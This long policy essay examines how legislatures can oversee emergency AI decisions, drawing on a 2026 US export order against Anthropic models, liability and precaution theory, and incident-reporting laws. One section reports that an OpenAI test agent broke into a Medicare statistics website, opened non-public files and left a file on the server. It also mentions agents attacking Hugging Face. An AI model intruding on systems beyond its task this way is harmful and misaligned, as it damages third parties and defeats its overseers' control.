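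The first relief came around the members' deadline, but this is weak evidence that their letter had any effect, because Anthropic's technical experts were already meeting officials in the week the members wrote.

According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and restrict access to Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. These conditions may be sensible, but they affect models that didn't exist yet, and the department negotiated them in private with one company while its main product was offline. Congress could have debated the same conditions in public and applied them to every developer.

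### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 about the budget of the bureau, which administers export controls. In his written statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to increase the bureau's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. He didn't mention the Anthropic order, so members had to raise it themselves.

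According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy formally review licence applications but don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters. His answer addressed licences, but the four House members had asked about the separate process for emerging technologies, so the dispute over the order's legal basis remained open.

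Kessler was also vague about the evidence. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models in another part of the department. The committee could therefore question Kessler about the procedure, but the people who might have explained the danger weren't there.

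In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Swift (2026) reports that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective standards across the government. When asked whether the administration would set public rules for the whole industry, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen."

Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still refuse, but it now has to consider that an export restriction may follow. Kessler's warning came close to making the review compulsory, although Congress had not voted to do so.

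Members of both parties criticised this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. His question was relevant at a budget hearing because the bureau wanted Congress to more than double its enforcement funding. The committee had no decision to make about the order itself, which Lutnick had withdrawn two weeks earlier.

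Congress had not legislated on such orders when the Atlantic Council published its analysis in July. The analysis proposes that the government give the commerce and intelligence committees a written finding of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours of such an order. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would have changed little here, because the controls lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because it would have reached the committees by June 14, four days before the House members wrote to ask for the same information.

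### An agent gets into a Medicare website

The Medicare case began with an internal test in which OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it then got into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

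The agent opened non-public files, read parts of the site's internal settings and left a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The harm was much smaller than anything in the grid example, but Parliament would have learned of a serious breach in the same way.

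OpenAI found the breach only because it was checking billions of past agent runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by August 12. On August 20, both Houses of Parliament created a joint committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026), which later questioned OpenAI about the breach. When the committee was created, OpenAI already knew about the breach but the government did not.

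On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Agency staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it around September 24.

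The 110 days between the breach and the parliamentary hearing divide into four parts:

- For up to 55 days, OpenAI had not noticed the breach.
- For 29 more days, it knew but had not told the government.
- For about 14 days, the government had the email but had not told the public.
- The hearing followed about 12 days later.

A law that required developers to report such incidents within three days could have saved about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 55 days, because the company had not yet found the incident. To shorten that period, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests or let someone else monitor them.

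The government's handling of the news is a further problem for Parliament. On September 18 an aide to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, worried that OpenAI might publish details of the incident. The agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. This agreement would let the developer and the government decide together when legislators find out. Secrecy can be reasonable while a website is still open to attack, but Services Australia had taken this one offline three days earlier.

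### The October hearing

The joint committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on October 6. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). An Australian committee would have found it hard to compel a witness in California.

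Kwon apologised and admitted that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to report an incident on partial information. His most important concession, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, was that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

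He also told the committee that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The agents had accessed data, some of it public, on at least five Australian government websites. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had found no further Australian cases. Kwon said that OpenAI was adding new monitoring during training and would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had looked for similar incidents on Australian government systems and found none.

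The hearing therefore put useful admissions on the record. An admission against a company's interest is fairly good evidence, so there is little reason to doubt that the delay happened or that the agency had missed the breach. Statements that there were no other cases are much weaker evidence, because only the companies had the logs. The committee could ask Kwon how carefully OpenAI had looked, but it had no obvious way to check the answer.

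### What Australia did next

Six days after the hearing, the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies who would report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This addresses the problem of the logs, because an expert inside the company wouldn't have to rely on what Kwon chose to say.

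The government had meanwhile commissioned its own rapid review. On November 10 it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting and independent checks of models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government expects to introduce its AI standards in Parliament in 2027. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. A new offence would normally apply only to later conduct, so it would not cover the June breach.

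The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Services Australia was one of the agencies that carried out the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It had taken five days to confirm OpenAI's warning, and was now helping to assess the government's response to that warning. Marles said the unpublished report showed that Australia had very good cybersecurity protections, a conclusion the public could not check.

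Parliament got some of the missing evidence through Senator Fatima Payman's request for the government's correspondence. On November 23, Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which include the dates in September and the discussion about keeping the breach quiet. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* shows that the joint committee had published its final report by the next day, so the documents came too late for it to make much use of them.

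No criminal case followed. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. It was answering a question that Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, had asked at an October hearing.

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants deadlines for reporting incidents, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies' systems.

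It also proposes protecting companies that report. Regulators could not use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could investigate independently and penalise the company on other evidence. This resembles the conditional indemnity that rewards disclosure, and it should make companies less afraid to report quickly. But a regulator may have no other evidence. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI had noticed anything, so the protection could amount to full immunity unless regulators or the evaluators can access the company's records. It would be safer to withdraw the protection from companies that report late, since a company that might otherwise wait 29 days would then have a good reason to report sooner.

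### The two timelines

The table counts days from each event, using the American date of the Medicare breach.

| Stage | Suspended Claude models | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Event | June 12 | June 18 |
| Developer knows | June 12 (day 0) | By August 12 (day 55) |
| Government knows | Before the order | September 10 (day 84) |
| Public knows | June 12 (day 0) | About September 24 (day 98) |
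| First questions from legislators | June 18 (day 6), by letter | October 6 (day 110), at the first hearing with OpenAI |
| Immediate problem ends | Controls withdrawn June 30 (day 18); Fable 5 returns July 1 (day 19) | Website offline September 15 (day 89) |
| Public testimony | Kessler, July 14 (day 32) | Kwon, October 6 (day 110) |
| Later result | No legislation by the time of the Atlantic Council's July analysis | Government plan November 10 (day 145); committee's final report by November 24 (day 159); legislation planned for 2027 |

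In both cases the immediate problem was over before anyone testified to a legislature. Legislators could still affect the next case, and the Australian committee was more successful at this than the four House members. Its formal inquiry was already under way, the company involved wanted to repair its reputation, and the government was planning AI rules anyway. These advantages make it difficult to say how much the hearing contributed to the November plan.

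Congress learned of the Claude order within hours because Anthropic announced it and its customers lost their service. If the department had told Anthropic to keep a model running for a secret purpose, no customer would have noticed. An emergency deployment is more like the Medicare breach in this respect, since a new model can work inside a control room without changing anything outsiders see. The grid example assumes that legislators hear of the deployment on day 10. The Medicare case suggests they would hear later than that unless an employee came forward or the power failed.

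## Review after irreversible harm

The damage in both 2026 cases was mostly repairable. In the grid example, the model could cause patients' deaths or leave behind a copy of itself that nobody can recall. Legislators who vote on day 30 may then be able to repair little of the harm.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In *Irreversibility* (2010), the law professor Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. He also discusses two narrower senses, in which a harm is irreversible because it closes off choices people might want later or because it destroys something irreplaceable. An earlier draft, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), traces the first sense to environmental economics and the second to environmental ethics. The theft of a copy of a model is irreversible mainly in the first sense, and a death is irreversible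 in the second.

For a legislature, harm is irreversible in practice if no later decision could undo it at an acceptable cost. Whether one could depends on what the deployment affected.

| What the deployment affected | Can anyone reverse it? | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's availability | Usually, within hours | The company can switch the model off everywhere | The company can switch off only its own copies |
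| Copies of the weights | Almost never, once an outsider has one | No outside copy exists | Permanent |
| Disclosed information | Passwords in days, the layout of a substation in years, private records never | Depends on what leaked | Depends on what leaked |
| Deaths | Never | Permanent | Permanent, and the copy may cause more |
| Institutions that depend on the model | Slowly, at a cost that rises with time | Grows for as long as the model runs | Same, for the official copies |

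Variant A is therefore only partly reversible. The company can end the deployment, but it can't bring back a patient who died on day 0. In variant B the copy is permanent, but the danger it poses may shrink. Utilities can repair the weaknesses the model can exploit, and in a few years a stolen frontier model may be no more capable than models anyone can download.

A utility's growing dependence on a model is harder to notice. If the model works well, the utility may let experienced operators go and stop practising manual control. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the term "retained option value" for an institution's practical freedom to change course after it has committed resources. The institution might modify the system, move to another provider or go back to simpler technology while keeping the service running. If the utility has none of these options left when legislators consider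 removing the model after two years, they have to choose between an unassessed model and a less reliable electricity supply, and will probably keep the model.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting to learn more before taking an action that can't be undone may have a benefit, which economists call quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Besides irreversibility, it requires uncertainty and a chance to learn something during the delay.

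The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from work that the French economist Claude Henry published the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness whose future value is uncertain. People who preserve it now can still develop it later, but they can't restore it once they have built on it. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more about its value will therefore develop too readily, even if the planner is neutral about risk and compares only average results.

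An invented version of the grid case shows how large this value can be. Suppose deploying the model at once saves 100 lives, but the model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that eventually kills 3,000 people. The expected value is the benefit minus the probability of the loss times its size. If the company can switch the model off as soon as the flaw appears, the flaw kills 300 people instead. The minister could also order a two-day test that finds every flaw, after which a sound model could still save 60 lives.

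| Decision at hour six | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once, with no way to stop the loss | 100 − 5% × 3,000 | −50 |
| Deploy at once, with a working off switch | 100 − 5% × 300 | +85 |
| Test for two days, then deploy only a sound model | 95% × 60 | +57 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

Without the switch, the minister should order the test. Waiting two days without testing would be pointless, since deploying then would have an expected value of 60 − 150, or −90, which is worse than never deploying. All 57 lives therefore come from what the test reveals, so the quasi-option value is 57.

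With the switch, the minister should deploy at once. Deploying two days later without a test would be worth 45 lives (60 − 15), so the test adds only 12 lives, while the delay loses 40. All the deaths in the example are irreversible, with or without the switch. The switch makes immediate deployment worthwhile because it limits how many people can die.

No two-day test of a frontier model would find every flaw. If the test caught only half of them, there would still be a 2.5% chance of deploying a flawed model after it passed. The expected value of testing and then deploying would fall to −16.5, so the minister should never deploy. Testing is better than leaving the model off only if the test catches at least about 61% of flaws. If the minister would otherwise have refused to deploy, a quick check that mainly reassures them could therefore do more harm than no check.

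Quasi-option value is more complicated when the decision is how much to do, not just whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade present benefits for later ones. Hospitals in a blackout are close to that situation because patients on ventilators need power immediately and can't wait for a safer grid.

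A pilot may avoid some of the harm of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a third choice, in which the firm spends a limited amount to learn how the technology works in its own organisation and decides on full deployment later. The minister could run the AI model in one control room for two days. But the paper cites an earlier warning that this reasoning applies only if the possible loss is limited and there is still a real decision to make. A pilot might meet both conditions in variant A, but it might not in variant B, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and could take it from a single control room.

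### The case against later review

These calculations do not include a vote on day 30. The limit of 300 deaths depends on someone using the switch promptly. If everyone waited for the legislature, deaths could reach 3,000 in variant A too.

The vote can change the result only if the minister considers it at hour six. Suppose a minister in variant B would deploy at once to look decisive, but orders the test because legislators might punish haste. The expected result improves from −50 to +57, a gain of 107 lives. In variant A, the same fear would lower the expected result from +85 to +57, a loss of 28 lives. As with indemnity, the prospect of review helps only if legislators treat the two cases differently.

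A critic could use this to argue that later review is useless against irreversible harm:

1. The harm is complete before legislators vote.
2. No later decision can repair it.
3. The prospect of review does not change what ministers and companies do.
4. A check before deployment would have produced a better decision.

If all four claims are true, the legislature has to control dangerous deployments in advance.

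The harm to patients who died during the attack is complete, but the harm from copied weights often is not, and most of it may come after day 30. Legislators can still pay for better defences, require utilities to replace exposed passwords and make the company tell defenders what the model can do. These measures do not retrieve the copy, but they may reduce the number of people it harms.

Whether later decisions can repair the harm depends on what people lost. Compensation can replace a dead patient's income, which matters to the family, but it can't restore the patient's life. It works much better for spoiled food or a factory's lost production. A legislature should therefore not treat a well-funded compensation scheme as permission to take the same risk again.

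The other two claims need more attention, because deterrence is the best reply to the critic, and checking first can also cause irreversible harm.

### Deterrence and the defendant who can't pay

Courts can't undo a death either, yet a company that expects to pay for deaths has a reason to prevent them. Deterrence works before the harm occurs, so it works even when the harm is permanent, as long as the company expects a penalty large enough relative to the harm.

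The threat of liability may not deter people who have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can take. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because other people would bear most of them.

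Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, added the chance that nobody sues. The victims may not know who caused the harm, or it may be spread over so many people that none of them has enough reason to go to court. In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the chance of a lawsuit, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two amounts lead to the same choice only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay for all the harm.

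Suppose the grid model has a 5% chance of causing $60 billion in harm. The developer has $20 billion, and there is a 50% chance that victims can trace the harm to its model and sue. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $500 million. Now suppose $400 million of extra safety work would halve the risk. This would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the developer is liable for any harm it causes, the work saves it only $250 million in expected payments, so a developer that thinks only about money will skip it.

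The result is better under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. A developer that does the safety work then avoids liability and saves the full $500 million, which is more than the work costs. Shavell found that this rule can lead even a company that couldn't pay for all the harm to take proper care, unless its assets are too small. A court would also have to decide what proper care meant at hour six of an attack. This would be difficult, though a legal duty to assess the model first would give the court a starting point.

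A similar limit applies to the minister. Dismissal, disgrace or prison may deter someone who has little money, but these penalties can't grow in proportion to the harm. Losing office, for example, is the same penalty whether the model kills 30 people or 3,000.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the defendant can pay, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well when the developer understands the risk better than the regulator does. Regulation works better when the developer can't pay or nobody will sue, because it requires care regardless of what the developer expects to happen in court. For these reasons, Shavell didn't think society should rely on liability alone for the greatest dangers.

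In Shavell's model, it is often best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would need on its own, since liability gives many companies a reason to exceed it. But if a company expects to pay very little, liability adds nothing, and the standard must be as high as it would be without it. In the grid case, the threat of lawsuits could therefore justify a shorter assessment in variant A, but it is a poor reason to relax the assessment in variant B, where victims may never learn which model harmed them.

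### Liability for catastrophic AI harm

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, as the default system for governing frontier AI in the United States. Some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to frontier AI developers already, though the details vary by state and courts have yet to settle them.

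It is less certain whether the companies could pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a developer that owes $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for a single company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, but that a sudden bill of this size would probably bankrupt the smaller start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their survival would depend on whether investors gave them more money or tried to withdraw their investment. Trout used financial figures from mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since then, so $20 billion threatens them less now, but a larger catastrophe could still cost more than they can pay.

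Existing insurance wouldn't close the gap in the grid case. According to Trout, current policies almost certainly exclude both warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so an insurer might have two grounds for refusing to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover a disaster in the low tens of billions of dollars, but with difficulty. It classes the collapse of critical infrastructure as nearly uninsurable and expects insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, the main danger in variant B.

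Companies that could buy more insurance may not want it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on covering losses that the victims would otherwise bear. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found drawbacks. Insurance improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful the company is, but weakens the company's incentive to be careful if the insurer can't. Such requirements may also shut out small companies whose work is worthwhile.

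Trout favours a narrow version, in which a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, covers a few large companies for catastrophic accidents only. The insurer would have good reason to inspect these companies closely, because so much of its money would be at stake in so few of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says it did not fund the research.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power because each industry could cause more harm than it could compensate. Nuclear law sets in advance who pays, when, and up to what limit, which helps victims get money quickly. But the harm can exceed that limit, and somebody has to bear the remaining losses.

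In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to punish companies before a catastrophe bankrupts them. He argues that courts should award punitive damages in cases of smaller harm if the conduct that caused it also risked a disaster nobody could pay for.

With the earlier figures, $40 billion of the $60 billion would be beyond the developer's means even if victims were certain to sue. At a 5% risk, the expected shortfall is $2 billion. If there is also a 20% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, an extra $10 billion in damages for each smaller accident would make up that $2 billion, and the developer could afford to pay it.

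Weil's approach is attractive because it acts while the company is still solvent. But the court would have to base a $10 billion award on a rough estimate of the probability of a disaster that never happened. If it put the risk at 1% instead of 5%, the award would be $2 billion. The approach also fails if the catastrophe happens without a smaller accident first.

Deterrence does not work against a harm so large that neither the defendant nor the court would survive it. Trout treats literally existential risks as uninsurable for this reason, although he expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would also reduce the risk of the largest ones if they have similar causes.

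### When waiting is irreversible

The critic's last claim, that a check before deployment leads to a better decision, depends on what people lose while they wait. The OECD points out that forgone benefits can be irreversible too. For example, a patient could die on day 1 because the minister was still testing the model.

Suppose that the attack is about to cut off every large hospital in the country. Deploying at once now saves 1,000 lives, and waiting saves nobody because the damage will be complete within two days. The risk from the model stays the same:

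1,000 − 5% × 3,000 = +850

The minister should deploy, even though the possible loss is permanent and three times as large as the benefit. A perfect test is now worthless because nobody will be left to save when the results arrive. In the original example, where waiting saves 57 lives on average, immediate deployment is the better choice if it saves more than 207 lives.

A legislature that reviews the decision on day 30 should therefore ask what the minister knew about both the model and the harm waiting would cause. If it considered only the model's flaw, it would punish the minister whenever the 5% risk came true, and the next minister would leave hospitals without power rather than take the risk.

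The opportunity for abuse is obvious. A minister who wants to avoid the test can claim that 1,000 people would have died during the delay, and nobody can observe what would have happened. The company may support the claim because it wants the contract.

### Precaution and its critics

Under the precautionary principle, which EU law applies to environmental policy, uncertainty about a danger does not justify failing to act against it. Stronger versions require whoever creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe, and require regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely.

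*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids any unproven risk forbids both. In the grid case, it would forbid the minister both to deploy an unassessed model and to leave hospitals exposed to the attack. In practice, people who use the principle tend to notice one danger and ignore the other.

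Sunstein still supports some precaution, and his *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles. Under one of them, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the first grid example, keeping that option is worth the 40 lives lost to the two-day delay. In the second example, it would mean losing 1,000 lives, which is far too many to avoid an expected loss of 150.

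The other principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from catastrophes. Politicians may delay precautions without good reason if the costs come now and the benefits come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than just risk, meaning they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

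The point about politicians applies strongly to variant B, because the minister can see the hospitals losing power tonight, while the stolen copy might do its damage after the next election. Legislators should expect ministers to give too little weight to the danger from the copy, and a rule made before the emergency could correct for this.

A rule based only on the worst case is too cautious, though. In the second example, the worst result of deploying is 3,000 deaths and the worst result of waiting is 1,000, so a minister following the rule would wait. The minister would then be accepting 1,000 certain deaths to avoid a gamble that would cause 150 deaths on average. The rule is easier to defend if a country could never recover from the worst case, because no later successes could then balance the loss.

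Waiting may also teach people very little. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models people learning about a dangerous technology either by using it, which is risky if they can't take it back, or by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The paper supports having regulators limit how fast a technology advances and adjust the limit as they learn, because restraint now preserves the option to stop later. But it describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal.

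The lack of serious harm is weak evidence against the letter. A gamble with a 5% chance of disaster avoids disaster 95% of the time, so a few good years don't show that the danger was small. What people learned from the newer systems is a better argument against the letter. That kind of learning matters in the grid case too, because a laboratory test may not reveal how the model behaves when a real control room is under attack.

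The minister also won't know that the risk is 5%. Suppose the experts can say only that it is between 1% and 10%. In the first example, the expected value of deploying at once without a switch ranges from +70 to −200, so the minister has a strong reason to wait for the test. In the second example, it ranges from +970 to +700, so the minister can act without settling the experts' disagreement.

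## Inquiry: whether legislators can learn of the danger and judge it in time

To judge the grid minister fairly on day 30, legislators have to find out what the minister knew at hour six. They may fail because nobody tells them about the deployment, because they lack the expertise to interpret the evidence, or because they understand the danger only after the harm is done. Each obstacle needs its own remedy. For example, legislators who are notified promptly may still need expert staff to interpret a model's test results.

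### How Congress hears of covert action

The United States has detailed rules for telling legislators about covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must approve each operation in a written "finding". If there is no time to write one first, someone must record the decision at once, and the president must produce the finding within 48 hours. The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts.

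In extraordinary circumstances that affect vital national interests, the president can limit the report to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The other committee members learn that a finding exists and receive a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must show them the finding or explain why it is still essential to withhold it. The president can also act without giving notice beforehand, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress doesn't vote on the operation in any of these cases. Members who object can argue in private or try to cut its funding.

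The law doesn't define "timely". In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales about ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them, and the Justice Department then argued that "timely" left the president almost unlimited discretion. Reagan had also signed an earlier finding meant to approve the CIA's part in one shipment retroactively, which his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed. In 1991 Congress banned retroactive findings but kept the words "timely fashion".

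Briefing eight legislators also doesn't ensure that they understand what they are told. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a secret briefing on the NSA surveillance that the telephone companies were helping with. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy. Once the programme was public, the administration partly defended itself by pointing out that it had briefed members of Congress.

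These rules wouldn't cover the grid deployment, because defending the domestic electricity supply isn't an operation to influence events abroad. A similar law for emergency AI could require notice by day 2. But if only eight leaders received the notice and they couldn't show the test results to an engineer, the minister would gain political cover without much scrutiny.

### What the Church Committee found

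Before the mid-1970s, a few senior members of Congress supervised the CIA informally, through small subcommittees that seldom met. In 1975, after press reports that the agency had spied on Americans, the Senate set up an investigating committee under Senator Frank Church. The committee found that the CIA had carried out about 900 major or sensitive covert projects and several thousand smaller ones since 1961.

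The Church Committee blamed Congress as well as the agencies. It said Congress had neither defined what domestic intelligence agencies could do nor uncovered their excesses. It also said some members had known of improper activities and not objected. In 1956, Senator Leverett Saltonstall had admitted that the CIA was willing to talk, but that members were reluctant to ask for information he personally would rather not have.

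Notifying legislators may not be enough. A legislator who learns on day 2 that an unassessed model is keeping the electricity grid running may prefer not to ask questions, because anyone who demands that the minister switch it off will share the blame for a blackout.

The inquiry led to lasting reforms, including permanent intelligence committees in both chambers. But some of the operations it examined were more than a decade old, so it could do little for the people they had harmed.

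### A confidential review of new models

The White House kept even the procedure for its voluntary review of frontier models secret. Developers submit new models for this review up to 30 days before release. On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the review framework, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details.

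Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted Congress to help write a public framework into law. In their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they gave officials 30 days to explain their policy on limiting access to advanced models, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. Two months later, on October 6, Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that Democrats were still pressing for answers.

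People outside Congress had no more success. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

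Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of the secrecy. It argues that the reviews mainly give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do in cyberattacks and defence, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private. That is a good reason to hide test results from foreign hackers, but a poor one to keep the procedure from the intelligence committees, which already hear about covert operations. Those committees may have seen the procedure privately, but the White House hasn't said so.

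### Questions about military AI

On October 29, 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing on how President Trump and his staff use AI chatbots and whether they keep records of what they ask. They cited press reports that Trump had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They also named two military cases as examples of AI misuse: a US strike on an Iranian school and preparations to intercept a ship that US forces had misidentified. They wanted the briefing by November 11 so that their committees would have time to act.

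On February 28, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including its Maven Smart System, had helped identify the school as a target. Military investigators thought US forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings when witnesses discussed the case at a congressional hearing in September, Military Times reports. The public therefore doesn't know whether AI contributed to the strike.

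Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If Raskin and Garcia then become the chairs of their committees, they may be able to issue subpoenas, more than ten months after the strike.

The Pentagon has to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but the law doesn't specifically require the Pentagon to disclose in it whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that Congress add this requirement. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said at the same hearing that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers instead of the government.

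### Where incident reports go

Developers in some places now have to report serious AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Legislators have no right to see each report under either law or under the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What legislators receive |
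|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | An anonymised annual summary from 2027; single reports only if officials choose to send them |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual report |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No individual reports |
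| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | No individual reports |

An annual summary can show legislators that incidents are becoming more common, but it can't help them on day 30. If it omits the company's name, they also won't know whom to question. Confidentiality is sensible because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, but a committee can receive the report in confidence, as the intelligence committees do.

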